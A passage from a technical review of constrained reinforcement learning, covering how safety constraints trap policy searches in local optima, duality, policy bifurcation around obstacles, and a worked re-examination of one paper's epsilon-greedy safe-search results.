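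The Bellman argument fails here because the set of safe actions at site two isn't fixed. The risky option is safe there if the cart was careful at site one, and unsafe otherwise. The general difficulty, as *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) describes it, is that the value of a decision may depend on the costs of earlier decisions and of decisions on other branches, so a single backward pass through the problem can't find the best policy.

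Under a safety constraint, the best action in a state can depend on where the agent starts. Without a constraint, some policy is always best from every state at once. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but lowers a second score by 1. Every later step on the right adds 1 to both, while staying on the left adds nothing. The expected discounted total of the second score must be at least zero. With γ = 0.4, moving right from the left state gives a total of −1 + 0.4/0.6 = −0.33, so an agent that always starts on the left has to stay there. An agent that starts in each state half the time can move right, because its average total is 0.67.

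### An uphill path through mixed policies

The trap disappears if the cart may choose at random. Let p be the probability that it takes the first risk and q the probability that it takes the second, with independent draws. Its expected reward is 5p + 8q, and the failure limit becomes

$$(1-0.1p)(1-0.1q) \ge 0.9, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \le \frac{1-p}{1-0.1p}$$

As the cart gives up the first risk little by little, the limit leaves room for more of the second:

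| p (first risk) | Highest permitted q (second risk) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.110 | 5.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 6.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 7.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 |

The reward rises along the whole path, so a search that takes small steps can get from 5 to 8 without breaking the limit. The path ends at a deterministic policy, so the cart needs randomness only on the way there. In the earlier wet-floor example, by contrast, the coin toss was the best policy under the budget.

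Starting from p = 1 and q = 0, the cart can improve only by changing both probabilities together, because lowering p alone loses reward and raising q alone breaks the limit. A search that adjusts one state at a time therefore stays stuck, however small its steps.

### Occupancy measures

The path exists because of a general property of mixed policies, which is easiest to see in terms of how often the agent does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a:

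$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. If they have the same discount factor, finding the best policy of a CMDP becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d$$

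$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s'$$

Here d is the budget and μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second line requires that the agent be in a state only as often as it starts in it or moves into it. The solution defines a policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/Σ_b ρ(s,b), in every state the agent visits. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment, and McMahan cites it for the result that linear programming finds the best mixed policy in polynomial time.

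In a linear program, every local optimum is a global optimum. Suppose the current policy has occupancy measure ρ and a better safe policy has ρ*. For any small fraction m, the mixture (1 − m)ρ + mρ* satisfies all the linear constraints, because ρ and ρ* both do. Its reward is a fraction m of the way from the current policy's reward to the better policy's. So whenever a better safe policy exists, some small change to the occupancy measure increases the reward.

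In the two-site example, the limit on failure probability isn't a sum over steps, but a budget of 0.1 expected failures is. If this budget replaces the limit, it requires p + q ≤ 1, and the same three deterministic policies meet it. Without the budget, the cart's possible policies form a square with the four deterministic policies at its corners. The budget cuts off the "risky, risky" corner along a straight line from "risky, careful" to "careful, risky". To get from one end of this line to the other, a search limited to deterministic policies has to pass through "careful, careful", which earns nothing, while a search that includes mixed policies can move directly along the line.

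Safety constraints can also make the best policy a randomised one, though it stays close to a deterministic one. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

### Why deterministic policies are hard

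If the cart may not randomise, finding the best policy means searching among the deterministic ones. Allowing two changes at once would let the cart escape the local optimum in the two-site example, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose the cart takes one risk that uses the entire budget of 0.1 expected failures and gives a reward of 10. Ten other sites offer risks that use 0.01 each and give a reward of 2 each, so the best policy takes those ten for a total of 20. To improve on 10, the cart has to drop the large risk and add at least six small ones in the same move. Choosing which risks to take is an instance of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space.

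*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) showed that finding the best deterministic policy of a discounted CMDP is NP-hard, because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case. A Hamiltonian cycle is a tour of a network that visits every node exactly once before returning to the start.

Discounting allows constraints to pick out such tours. A deterministic policy that returns to the start every k steps makes 1/(1 − γᵏ) discounted visits there. In a network of n nodes, an upper and a lower limit can together fix this number at exactly 1/(1 − γⁿ). The only deterministic policies that meet both limits are those that return every n steps, which are the tours. A mixed policy could meet them without finding a tour, by averaging short loops with routes that never return.

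A local search over deterministic policies would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently if it could check all its permitted small changes quickly, never got trapped in a local optimum and always finished in a reasonable number of steps. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this. If they are right, every local search that checks its changes quickly must, on some problems, either get trapped or take impractically many steps.

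The difficulty arises even without a numerical budget. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers deterministic policies that reach a target with the highest possible probability. Deciding whether any of these policies stays below a given cost is NP-complete.

One practical answer is to accept a method that is slow in the worst case. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) formulates the task as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables can, for example, permit only one action per state. When all rewards and costs have the same discount factor, this method finds the best deterministic policy, while earlier methods could find only randomised ones.

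McMahan instead accepts a small loss of reward. His algorithm turns the question around and asks for the lowest cost at which the agent can meet a given demand for reward. In each state, the agent picks an action and divides the remaining demand among the states that might follow. For the two-site cart, a demand of 8 leaves two possibilities:

- If the cart takes the first risk, it still needs 3, which only the second risk can supply. The total is 0.2 expected failures.
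- If the cart is careful at first, it needs all 8 from the second site. The total is 0.1.

The second possibility fits the budget. Any demand above 8 requires taking both risks, which uses 0.2 and exceeds the budget, so 8 is the highest demand the cart can meet.

There can be exponentially many demands to consider, so the algorithm rounds them down. Rounding a demand may cost a little reward but never breaks the budget. McMahan proves that the resulting policy comes within ε of the best reward, in a time that grows at most in proportion to

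$$H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3 / \epsilon^3$$

for H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of size up to $r_{\max}$. This is polynomial, but the bound grows 128-fold when the horizon doubles. The method also doesn't cover limits on failure probability. For those, and for several of its constraints at once, even approximation is provably intractable.

### When the agent also needs memory

Some constraints resist mixing as well. Gan and Mandal study a rule that the expected cost of the rest of the run must stay within a bound after every history the agent can reach:

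$$V_c^\pi(h) \le \theta(s_t)$$

Here $h$ is the history up to time $t$, $V_c^\pi(h)$ is the expected discounted cost from then on, and $\theta(s_t)$ is a threshold that depends on the current state. The constraint resembles a state-wise constraint because it applies in every state. But it limits what the agent will do later, so it doesn't reduce to a safe action set for each state.

In their example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability and then passes through a third. There the agent chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and an action with no reward and no cost. The safety constraint requires an expected cost of 0 for runs from the first starting state, but allows an expected cost of up to 1 for runs from the second.

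A policy that depends only on the current state must behave the same way in both kinds of run. Taking the costly action with any positive probability would break the rule for runs that start in the first state, so the policy must never take it and earns nothing. An agent that remembers where it started can take the costly action on half of the runs and earn γ/2 on average.

Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best memoryless policy is NP-hard. If the policy can use memory, an approximate solution can be found in polynomial time, even if the agent may break each bound only slightly. Their algorithm keeps, for every state, the set of reward and cost combinations that remain achievable. The operator that updates these sets is generally not a contraction, so they had to prove convergence another way.

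### Putting a price on risk

For an ordinary CMDP with mixed policies, there is another way around the trap. Instead of imposing the budget directly, the designer charges the agent a price λ per unit of cost. The objective becomes the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - V_c(\pi)\big)$$

where $V_r$ is expected reward and $V_c$ expected cost. For a fixed price, this is an ordinary problem with reward r − λc and no budget. At a price of 60 per expected failure, the first risk in the two-site example is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and the second 8 − 6 = 2. The cart can decide about each site separately and arrives at "careful, risky". Any price between 50 and 80 works.

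The highest value of the Lagrangian is at least the best safe reward, because a safe policy gets a bonus for any unused budget. The dual problem is to choose the multiplier that makes this upper bound as low as possible, and the duality gap is the remaining difference between the bound and the best safe reward. In the example, a multiplier of 60 gives a bound of 2 + 60 × 0.1 = 8, which equals the best safe reward, so the gap is zero.

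Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds in general for mixed policies, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. The proof relies on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. Because the agent can mix policies, the best reward is a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. With half the budget, the two-site cart can take the second risk half of the time and earn 4, whereas a deterministic cart earns nothing until the budget allows a whole risk.

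In the example of the cart on the wet floor, the shortcut adds 1.4 to the expected reward and 0.2 to the expected number of steps in the spill, so the two routes are equally good when each step in the spill carries a penalty of 7. At that penalty the bound is 8.8, which is the value of choosing between the routes by coin toss. Without mixing, the best safe policy is deterministic and worth 8.1, which leaves a gap of 0.7.

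A zero duality gap also doesn't mean that maximizing the Lagrangian gives a safe policy. With a multiplier slightly below 7, the cart always takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget, and with one slightly above 7, it always takes the corridor. An algorithm that raises the multiplier after a violation and lowers it otherwise can keep alternating between these two policies. The average over many rounds may satisfy the budget even if the policy from the last round does not. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) object to guarantees about averages for this reason in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, and add that averaging the parameters of several neural networks generally makes no sense.

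The result can fail if the agent doesn't know the model and has to prepare for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval. The duality gap is positive but vanishes when the interval shrinks to a point.

### How neural-network policies still get stuck

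*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero duality gap that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right Lagrange multipliers. But ordinary reinforcement learning is still difficult with a neural network, because neither the reward nor the cost is a concave or convex function of the network's parameters θ. The uphill path through occupancy measures still exists, but a small step along it may require a large change in the parameters, or a policy that the network can't represent.

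A policy for the two sites with a single parameter t shows the effect. Suppose the cart takes the first risk with probability (1 − t)² and the second with probability t². At t = 0 it follows "risky, careful" and at t = 1 "careful, risky", and every policy in between satisfies p + q ≤ 1. But its reward,

$$5(1-t)^2 + 8t^2$$

falls from 5 to about 3.1 before it rises to 8. The cart is back at a local optimum, this time with respect to t. The constraint and the two end points are the same as before, and mixing is allowed throughout. The policy's parameter simply takes it on a detour through policies that leave much of the budget unused.

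Wolf and colleagues identify conditions under which this can't happen. Their agent tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible over states and actions while satisfying a constraint. They prove that the final policy from a policy-gradient method with a penalty for violations is close to the global optimum. The proof covers finite problems in which every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. In these problems, if the policy uses a suitable table of parameters for each state and action, small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the parameters. This isn't guaranteed in general for a neural network that shares its parameters across states, and their continuous-control experiments go beyond their theory.

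Paternain and colleagues do extend their result to parametrised policies. If the network can imitate every policy to within an error of ε in each state, the loss from solving the dual problem is at most

$$\big(B_0 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and B bound the reward and the constraint signals, and λ holds the prices for a slightly stricter problem. With both bounds and a single price equal to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, on a scale where total reward can reach 100.

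This bound applies to the best parameters, and Paternain and colleagues' convergence proof for their algorithm assumes that the learner finds nearly the best parameters for every penalty weight. The proof therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the learner avoids bad local optima. They also acknowledge that most networks used in practice output only the mean of a distribution, or its mean and variance. Such networks can't imitate every policy.

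An experiment tested the theory on a grid where the agent can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap nearly vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm solved the penalized problem in each round, and it shrank more slowly when each round used a single policy-gradient step. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. The gap grew when the policy had to treat groups of squares alike, and with very large groups the agent learned no successful policy. These results support the theory on a small problem with a table of parameters, but they aren't evidence that large networks avoid bad local optima.

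### Left or right of an obstacle

A limited policy can create a local optimum even under a state-wise constraint. In the earlier cart example, suppose the pillar stands in the middle of an aisle, so the cart should pass it on the left from the left half of the aisle and on the right from the right half. A network that outputs one steering angle changes that angle continuously with the cart's position. If it steers left from one side and right from the other, it must steer straight ahead from some point in between, and the cart hits the pillar.

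Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this situation with topology. A loop of positions around an obstacle can't shrink to a point without crossing it. A continuous policy moves nearby starting points along nearby paths, so it can't tear such a loop open. From this they derive two results:

- If the best set of paths goes around an obstacle on both sides, no continuous policy can produce it. A continuous policy may still be safe if it sends every run around the same side, but some runs then take a long detour.
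- If the possible starting points surround the obstacle and the goal region has no hole in it, no continuous policy is both safe and sure to reach the goal.

The first result explains how the cart can get stuck. "Always pass on the left" is safe, but passing on the right would be better for runs from the right half. A continuous policy can't make that change without steering some runs into the pillar. In a finite model with a separate choice for each position, the Bellman argument applies, and the cart could switch one position at a time.

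Zou and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to avoid a stationary obstacle. Their method and a standard method with a continuous policy earned similarly high rewards and appeared equally safe when runs began at a limited number of random positions. But across starting points 1 centimetre left of the centre line, on the line and 1 centimetre right of it, their method switched sides abruptly, while the continuous policy changed its steering gradually and violated the constraint. In a test with a real mobile robot, the continuous policy avoided the obstacle when starting from the sides but hit it when starting from the centre.

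Random tests can miss such a fault. If a vehicle collides only when it starts in a strip 1.2 centimetres wide on a road 2 metres wide, 0.6% of random starts end in a collision, and 100 test runs have a 55% chance of including no collisions.

The method of Zou and colleagues gives the policy several candidate actions, each with its own normal distribution and a weight. During training, the agent samples from this mixture. After training, it takes the mean of the candidate with the highest weight, so a small change in position can switch the choice from left to right.

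Whether the safety constraint creates a local optimum depends on whether the policy averages actions or probability distributions. The average of "steer left" and "steer right" is "drive straight on", which is unsafe. If the policy instead averages a distribution for each side, it picks left or right at random, and either choice is safe if the cart sticks to it. The weights can therefore shift gradually from one side to the other while every run stays clear of the pillar, just as the two-site cart could move from one risk to the other. A single normal distribution centred on "straight on" doesn't allow this safe shift, however much noise it adds.

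Methods that certify new policies step by step rely on a similar connection. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the certified set grows to cover its target. The proof assumes that policies in the target can be reached from those known to be safe at the start by a continuous path of policies within the target.

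## Does random choice from the safe set get a search unstuck?

Makarova and Abbas tested this idea directly. They gave their agent every reward and transition probability, so any benefit of randomness had to come from a better search for policies.

The rules they have in mind are social or ethical. A home-care robot, for example, might finish its chores fastest in an order that goes against the household's customs, such as serving breakfast before the shower. They write the content of such rules as formulas of the form

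$$P_{\ge\lambda}(\Phi\ \mathcal{U}\ \Psi)$$

The formula requires that, with probability at least λ, the agent reaches a state where Ψ holds and passes only through states where Φ holds until then. It applies from the starting state, so it is a start-state constraint, which can trap a search. The agent has to find the highest-value deterministic policy that satisfies it.

### The algorithm

The search starts from any policy π that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time. In each state s it takes these steps:

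1. It computes the value of the current policy, and the probability $x_{s'}$ of satisfying the formula from each state s′ under that policy.
2. For each action a, it looks one step ahead and averages those probabilities: $Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,x_{s'}$
3. It keeps the actions with $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$ as the safe action set. If the agent can't satisfy the formula from s at all, every action stays in the set.
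4. It picks an action from this set by ε-greedy selection.
5. If ε is zero, it adopts the action only if that improves the policy. If ε is positive, it adopts the action in any case, even if the policy gets worse.

The search ends when a full pass through the states changes nothing. A positive ε lets the search accept a worse policy that may lead to a better one later.

Makarova and Abbas give a proof that, for ε = 0, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that satisfies the formula and that no valid change of action in a single state improves. They argue that every update keeps the policy safe and raises the value of some state, and that there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the search must stop. It stops only when no valid action in any state would raise the value. For ε > 0, they say that the search will visit a best policy with probability 1 given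 unlimited time, but that this is of little practical use because it amounts to little more than brute force. The search can also leave the best policy again on its next pass, so visiting it doesn't guarantee that the search ends with it.

### The reported results

The experiments use two small models, MDP1 with four states and MDP2 with six. Makarova and Abbas found the best safe deterministic policy for each by listing all policies, and compared it with the result of greedy search.

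| Model | Requirement | Greedy search | Best safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP1 | reach state 3 with probability 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| MDP1 | reach state 2 before state 3 with probability 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| MDP2 | reach s2 with probability 0.3 | 26.03 | 78.71 |
| MDP2 | reach a goal without touching the hazard, with probability 0.85 | a local maximum, value not reported | 168.42 |

They then ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several values of ε. With the simple reachability requirement, values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best. Smaller values left more runs in local optima, and larger ones kept the policy from converging. With the hazard requirement, the success rate was lower at every value of ε, and the best result was 42 successful runs out of 100, at ε = 0.4.

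The text discusses the first of these results under MDP2, but the figure caption names MDP1. MDP2 is more likely, because the experimental plan uses positive ε only for MDP2, and greedy search had already found the best policy on MDP1.

### Recalculating the six-state model

MDP2 is small enough to check by hand. It comes from Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, where it represents a robot on a three-by-two grid. Makarova and Abbas add a reward for each step the robot spends in a square.

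| Square | Reward | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| s0, the start | 1 | east: 0.6 to s1, 0.4 stay; south: 0.8 to s3, 0.1 to s1, 0.1 to s4 |
| s1, the hazard | 2 | east: to s2; south: 0.5 to s2, 0.5 to s4 |
| s2, a goal | 3 | none, the robot stays for good |
| s3, a goal | 20 | none, the robot stays for good |
| s4 | 0 | east: to s5; west: 0.6 to s3, 0.4 stay |
| s5 | 0 | north: 0.9 to s2, 0.1 stay; west: to s4 |

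The paper doesn't give a discount factor, but γ = 0.9 reproduces its values for this model except for one starting value, which is printed as 149.71 but comes out as 149.77.

With this discount, s2 is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and s3 is worth 200. The robot would therefore like to end up in s3, while the requirement forces it to reach s2 at least 30% of the time. The greedy search stopped at a policy that goes east in s0, s1 and s4 and north in s5. Under this policy s1 is worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, and the start is worth

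$$V(s_0) = \frac{1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 29}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.4} = 26.03$$

No safe change in a single state raises this number:

| Change | Value of the start | Probability of reaching s2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.03 | 1 |
| south in s0 | 149.77 | 0.20, too low |
| south in s1 | 23.77 | 1 |
| west in s4 | 26.03 | 1 |
| west in s5 | 26.03 | 1 |
| south in s1 and west in s4 | 78.71 | 0.50 |

The best policy differs from the current one in two states, s1 and s4. Going south in s1 helps only if the robot then goes west from s4 to the rich square. Changing only the action in s4 doesn't affect the value at the start, because the robot never reaches s4 under the current policy. So the current policy is a local optimum if the search changes the action in one state at a time and compares only values at the start.

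### Would ordinary policy improvement have got stuck?

Ordinary policy iteration compares the actions in each state, including states the agent doesn't currently visit. In s4, going east is worth 24.03, while going west once and then following the old policy is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 24.03) = 116.65. Policy iteration therefore switches to west, which raises the value of s4 to 168.75. South in s1 is now worth 91.44, compared with 29 for east, so it switches there too and arrives at 78.71. Both switches improve the policy and keep it safe, and neither requires a random choice.

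The constraint in this example is also equivalent to forbidding one action in s0. Every policy that goes south in s0 reaches s2 with a probability of at most 0.2, and every policy that goes east there reaches s2 with a probability of at least 0.5, so the requirement of 0.3 separates the two actions. The safe action sets are therefore fixed, and by the Bellman argument for fixed sets, ordinary policy iteration cannot get trapped.

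Why the published run stopped is harder to explain. Under the printed rules, west was a valid action in s4, since its one-step probability was 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, above the threshold of 0.3. It also had a much higher action value. Accepting only changes that raise the value of the start would explain why the program kept its action in s4, but not why it changed s5 from west to north, which left the start's value at 26.03.

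One other rule would also reproduce the run: the program requires the robot to reach s2 with probability 0.3 from whichever state it is revising, taking the new action every time it visits that state. Going west fails this test in s4 because it always leads to s3 eventually, while going north passes in s5. If the program used this rule, the search got stuck because its safety test was stricter than the constraint. The best policy would also fail the test, since it goes west in s4.

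Choosing west at random in s4 causes no loss at the start, and the next change is an improvement, so a search that accepted ties could also escape. This case therefore isn't evidence that a search must accept a loss to escape, whichever rule the program used.

78.71 is the best value only among deterministic policies. Makarova and Abbas leave out random policies because a deterministic one is often optimal, but here a random one does better. Suppose the robot chooses a policy once before each run, taking the one worth 149.77 with probability 7/8 and the one worth 26.03 with probability 1/8. It then reaches s2 with exactly the required probability, 7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 = 0.3, and earns about 134.3 on average.

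### The run that escaped

Makarova and Abbas also print one run with positive ε, under the requirement to reach a goal without touching the hazard. They present it as an escape from a local optimum. To satisfy this requirement the robot has to go south in s0 and must not shuttle between s4 and s5 forever. The choices that matter for the value are then those in s1 and s4:

| | East in s4 (with north in s5) | West in s4 |
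|---|---|---|
| East in s1 | 149.77 | 162.80 |
| South in s1 | 149.53 | 168.42 |

The run began in the top left cell, moved down to 149.53 and then across to 168.42. The first step lowered the value by about 0.24. But the search could have improved the value at both steps by moving across first, to 162.80, and then down to 168.42. From every safe policy in this problem, steps that each raise the value lead to the best policy. So the starting policy wasn't a local optimum, and the run doesn't show that the search needed to lower the value.

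The success rates are puzzling for the same reason. In every safe policy except the best, at least one state has a better valid action. With ε = 0.1, the search takes that action on about 95% of its visits to that state. Under the printed rules, about nine runs in ten should end at the best policy, yet Makarova and Abbas report no rate above 42% for any ε. The program may have stopped after very few passes or differed from the printed algorithm in some other way. Either way, 42 out of 100 is a poor measure of how well random choice gets a search out of local optima, because this problem has none under the printed rules.

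### An error in the safety check

The theorem assumes that every update keeps the policy safe, but the test as printed doesn't ensure this. It evaluates taking the new action once and then following the old policy, but the updated agent will take the new action every time it returns to the state.

The following counterexample isn't in the paper. Suppose a robot must reach a charging station with probability at least 0.5. It starts in a room that gives a reward of 10 per step, and everything else gives 0. The action "leave" always takes it to the station. The action "linger" keeps it in the room with probability 0.9 and breaks the robot with probability 0.1.

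Under "always leave", the robot succeeds with probability 1, so the test gives "linger" a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, well above 0.5. Lingering also raises the value of the room from 10 to 10/(1 − 0.81) = 52.6, so the greedy search adopts it. But a robot that always lingers never reaches the station and eventually breaks. The search stops at this unsafe policy because going back to "leave" would lower the value. This happens even with ε = 0, which contradicts the theorem.

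The same thing can happen in MDP2 when ε is positive. One example, under the hazard requirement, is the policy that goes east in s4 and north in s5. The test permits a random switch to west in s5 because the robot can reach a goal from s4 under the old policy. But after the switch, the robot goes back and forth between s4 and s5 forever. Its probability of success from the start falls from 0.9 to 0.8, below the required 0.85.

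The test can also be too strict. It requires probability λ in every state it revises, but the constraint applies only to the start. A robot that enters some state once in a hundred runs could fail there every time and still meet an overall requirement of λ = 0.5.

*A policy improvement method for constrained average Markov decision processes* describes an earlier method with a sounder test for a different kind of constraint, a limit on average cost per step. The test compares each action's expected cost with the old policy's expected cost in that state plus a fixed slack, instead of with one threshold for all states. If every chosen action passes, the average cost can rise by at most the slack, so the designer can set the slack to the difference between the limit and the old policy's average cost. This method also converges only to a local optimum.

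This comparison isn't enough for reachability. An action that leads back to the same state with certainty has the same one-step score as the old policy, but an agent that keeps repeating it never reaches the goal. Kwiatkowska and Parker warn that choosing actions to maximise the probability of reaching a goal takes more care than choosing them to minimise it. The simplest fix is to compute the probability of success from the start under the complete new policy before adopting it. In a model with six states, this means solving a few linear equations. With that check, the rest of the proof for greedy search holds, although the result is still only a local optimum.

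### What the stopping rule measures

The search stops only after a pass in which no action changes. With a positive ε, random draws keep changing actions even at the best policy. Under the hazard requirement, three states have two valid actions each at that policy. Each of them changes with probability ε/2, so a whole pass is quiet with probability

$$(1 - \epsilon/2)^3$$

This is 86% for ε = 0.1 and 51% for ε = 0.4, but only 13% for ε = 1. A run with a high ε may find the best policy early, leave it again and run out of time without counting as a success. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that more exploration helps only after many iterations, more than they ran. The decline at high ε may therefore be due more to the stopping rule than to the search.

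The two-site cart shows why it matters to keep the best policy found. The cart has a true local optimum worth 5, and a search that makes single changes can get from there to the best policy, worth 8, only by passing through a policy worth 0. Suppose an ε-greedy search uses a correct safety check, visits the first site before the second on each pass, and has ε = 0.1. The search gets from 5 to 8 with probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 per pass, which takes about 21 passes on average. But it later drops back to 0 and usually returns from there to 5. In the long run, it holds the best policy at the end of only 49% of passes.

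If the search records the best policy it has seen, it has a more than 99% chance of finding the policy worth 8 within 100 passes. *An evolutionary random policy search algorithm for solving markov decision processes* (2007) describes a method of this kind, which keeps an "elite" policy from each round. The paper proves that these policies converge to an optimal policy with probability 1 for problems without safety constraints.

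Another remedy is to reduce ε over time, so that the search explores more at first and less later. Makarova and Abbas mention varying ε as an option but report no test of it.

### Random restarts

The most obvious alternative to random choice is to keep the search greedy and start it several times from different safe policies. Makarova and Abbas don't make this comparison, but its outcome is easy to work out for MDP2. The robot has two actions in each of four squares, so there are 16 deterministic policies, eight of which satisfy the requirement to reach s2 with probability 0.3.

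Suppose the search accepts only changes that raise the value of the start, the rule that makes 26.03 a trap. If it goes through the squares in order, it reaches 78.71 from four of the eight safe policies. Two of these are already optimal, and the other two already go west in s4. A random restart therefore succeeds half of the time, and the probability that at least one of five restarts succeeds is 97%. A search that compares all single changes and takes the best one succeeds from six of the eight policies.

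Makarova and Abbas report a running time of about 0.05 seconds for this problem, so a hundred restarts would take around five seconds. Listing all 16 policies is simpler, and it is how they found the optimum. On a problem this small, random search cannot show an advantage over exhaustive search.

Restarting a greedy search works less well as problems grow. Suppose a warehouse contains ten separate copies of a trap, and a greedy search escapes each one from half of its starting points. A restart succeeds only if the search escapes all ten, which happens on average once in 1,024 attempts. A search that makes occasional random moves can escape the traps one at a time without losing its progress on the others. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, report a similar result for a problem made of N identical, independent parts. With a suitable amount of randomness, the expected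 time to find the optimum grows only polynomially with N, and the method beats greedy search with restarts.

An exact search can also avoid getting stuck without randomness. The algorithm in Chang (2014), *An exact iterative search algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes*, generates a series of ever better safe policies that ends at an optimal one. In the worst case, it needs as many rounds as there are policies.

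### Simulated annealing

The method that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe, simulated annealing, also accepts worse solutions at random, but large losses are less likely than small ones. It proposes a random neighbouring solution and always accepts an improvement. If the proposal would lower the value by Δ, it accepts with probability

$$\exp(-\Delta/T)$$

The temperature T works much like the one in softmax selection, and the method usually lowers it over time. By contrast, the ε-greedy search is as likely to choose a very poor action as a slightly inferior one, provided both are safe.

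On the two-site cart, this difference favours the better policy. At T = 2, annealing accepts a proposed drop from 5 to 0 with probability 8.2% and one from 8 to 0 with probability 1.8%, so it leaves the local optimum more readily than the global one. If T stays at 2, the search holds the best policy 81% of the time in the long run. If T stays at 1, that rises to 95%, but the search accepts the drop from 5 only once in about 150 proposals.

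Hajek worked out how slowly the temperature has to fall in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. With the schedule

$$T(t) = \frac{c}{\log(1+t)}$$

the probability of being at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local optimum that isn't global. Depth here means the loss the search has to accept on the easiest way out. For the two-site cart it is 5. With c = 5, the temperature falls to 1 after about 150 steps and to 0.5 after about 22,000, in a problem with only three safe policies.

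Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that such theorems establish little. The constants in the bounds are often larger than the number of solutions, so the analysis can't even show that annealing is better than checking every solution. When they wrote, there were also no convincing theoretical arguments for using a falling temperature rather than a constant one. They advise users to keep track of the best solution found so far.

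Simulated annealing had mixed results in the studies reviewed. For dividing networks into two parts, its solutions were at best about 5% better than those of the best traditional methods given the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, it beat repeated runs of simple local searches but consistently did worse than a specialised algorithm. Annealing was most useful where nobody understood the problem's structure well enough to design a better method. For a small constrained decision problem with a known model, methods that use the problem's structure already exist.

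### Noise and flat regions

Noise can also help methods that adjust probabilities by following a gradient. These methods often stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads uphill. A small random push is usually enough to move the search in that direction, and the search needn't incur a large loss on the way.

The policy worth 26.03 in MDP2 resembles a saddle point. Let p be the probability of going south in s1 and q the probability of going west in s4. At p = 0 the robot never visits s4, so changing q doesn't affect the value of the start state, and the gradient with respect to q is zero. If noise keeps p slightly above zero, the robot occasionally reaches s4, and raising q improves the policy. Once q exceeds about 6%, going south in s1 is better than going east, and both probabilities can rise until the policy is worth 78.71. Every policy along this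 path satisfies the requirement.

If every nearby policy is worse, noise has to carry the search through a region of lower value to reach a better policy. The chance of that falls quickly as the values in the region get lower or the region gets wider. Replacing one large risk with ten small ones, as in the knapsack example, is much harder for random changes than finding one overlooked action in s4.

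## How much randomness does learning theory require?

The searches in the previous section were given every reward and transition probability. An agent that learns from experience gets information only about the actions it has tried, so theorems about such agents require it to keep trying all of them. Choosing at random is the simplest way to do this, but some methods with strong guarantees explore deterministically.

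### Trying every safe action infinitely often

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied agents that keep a table with one estimate for each state and action. After every step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took towards a target. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, while a method called SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next:

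$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

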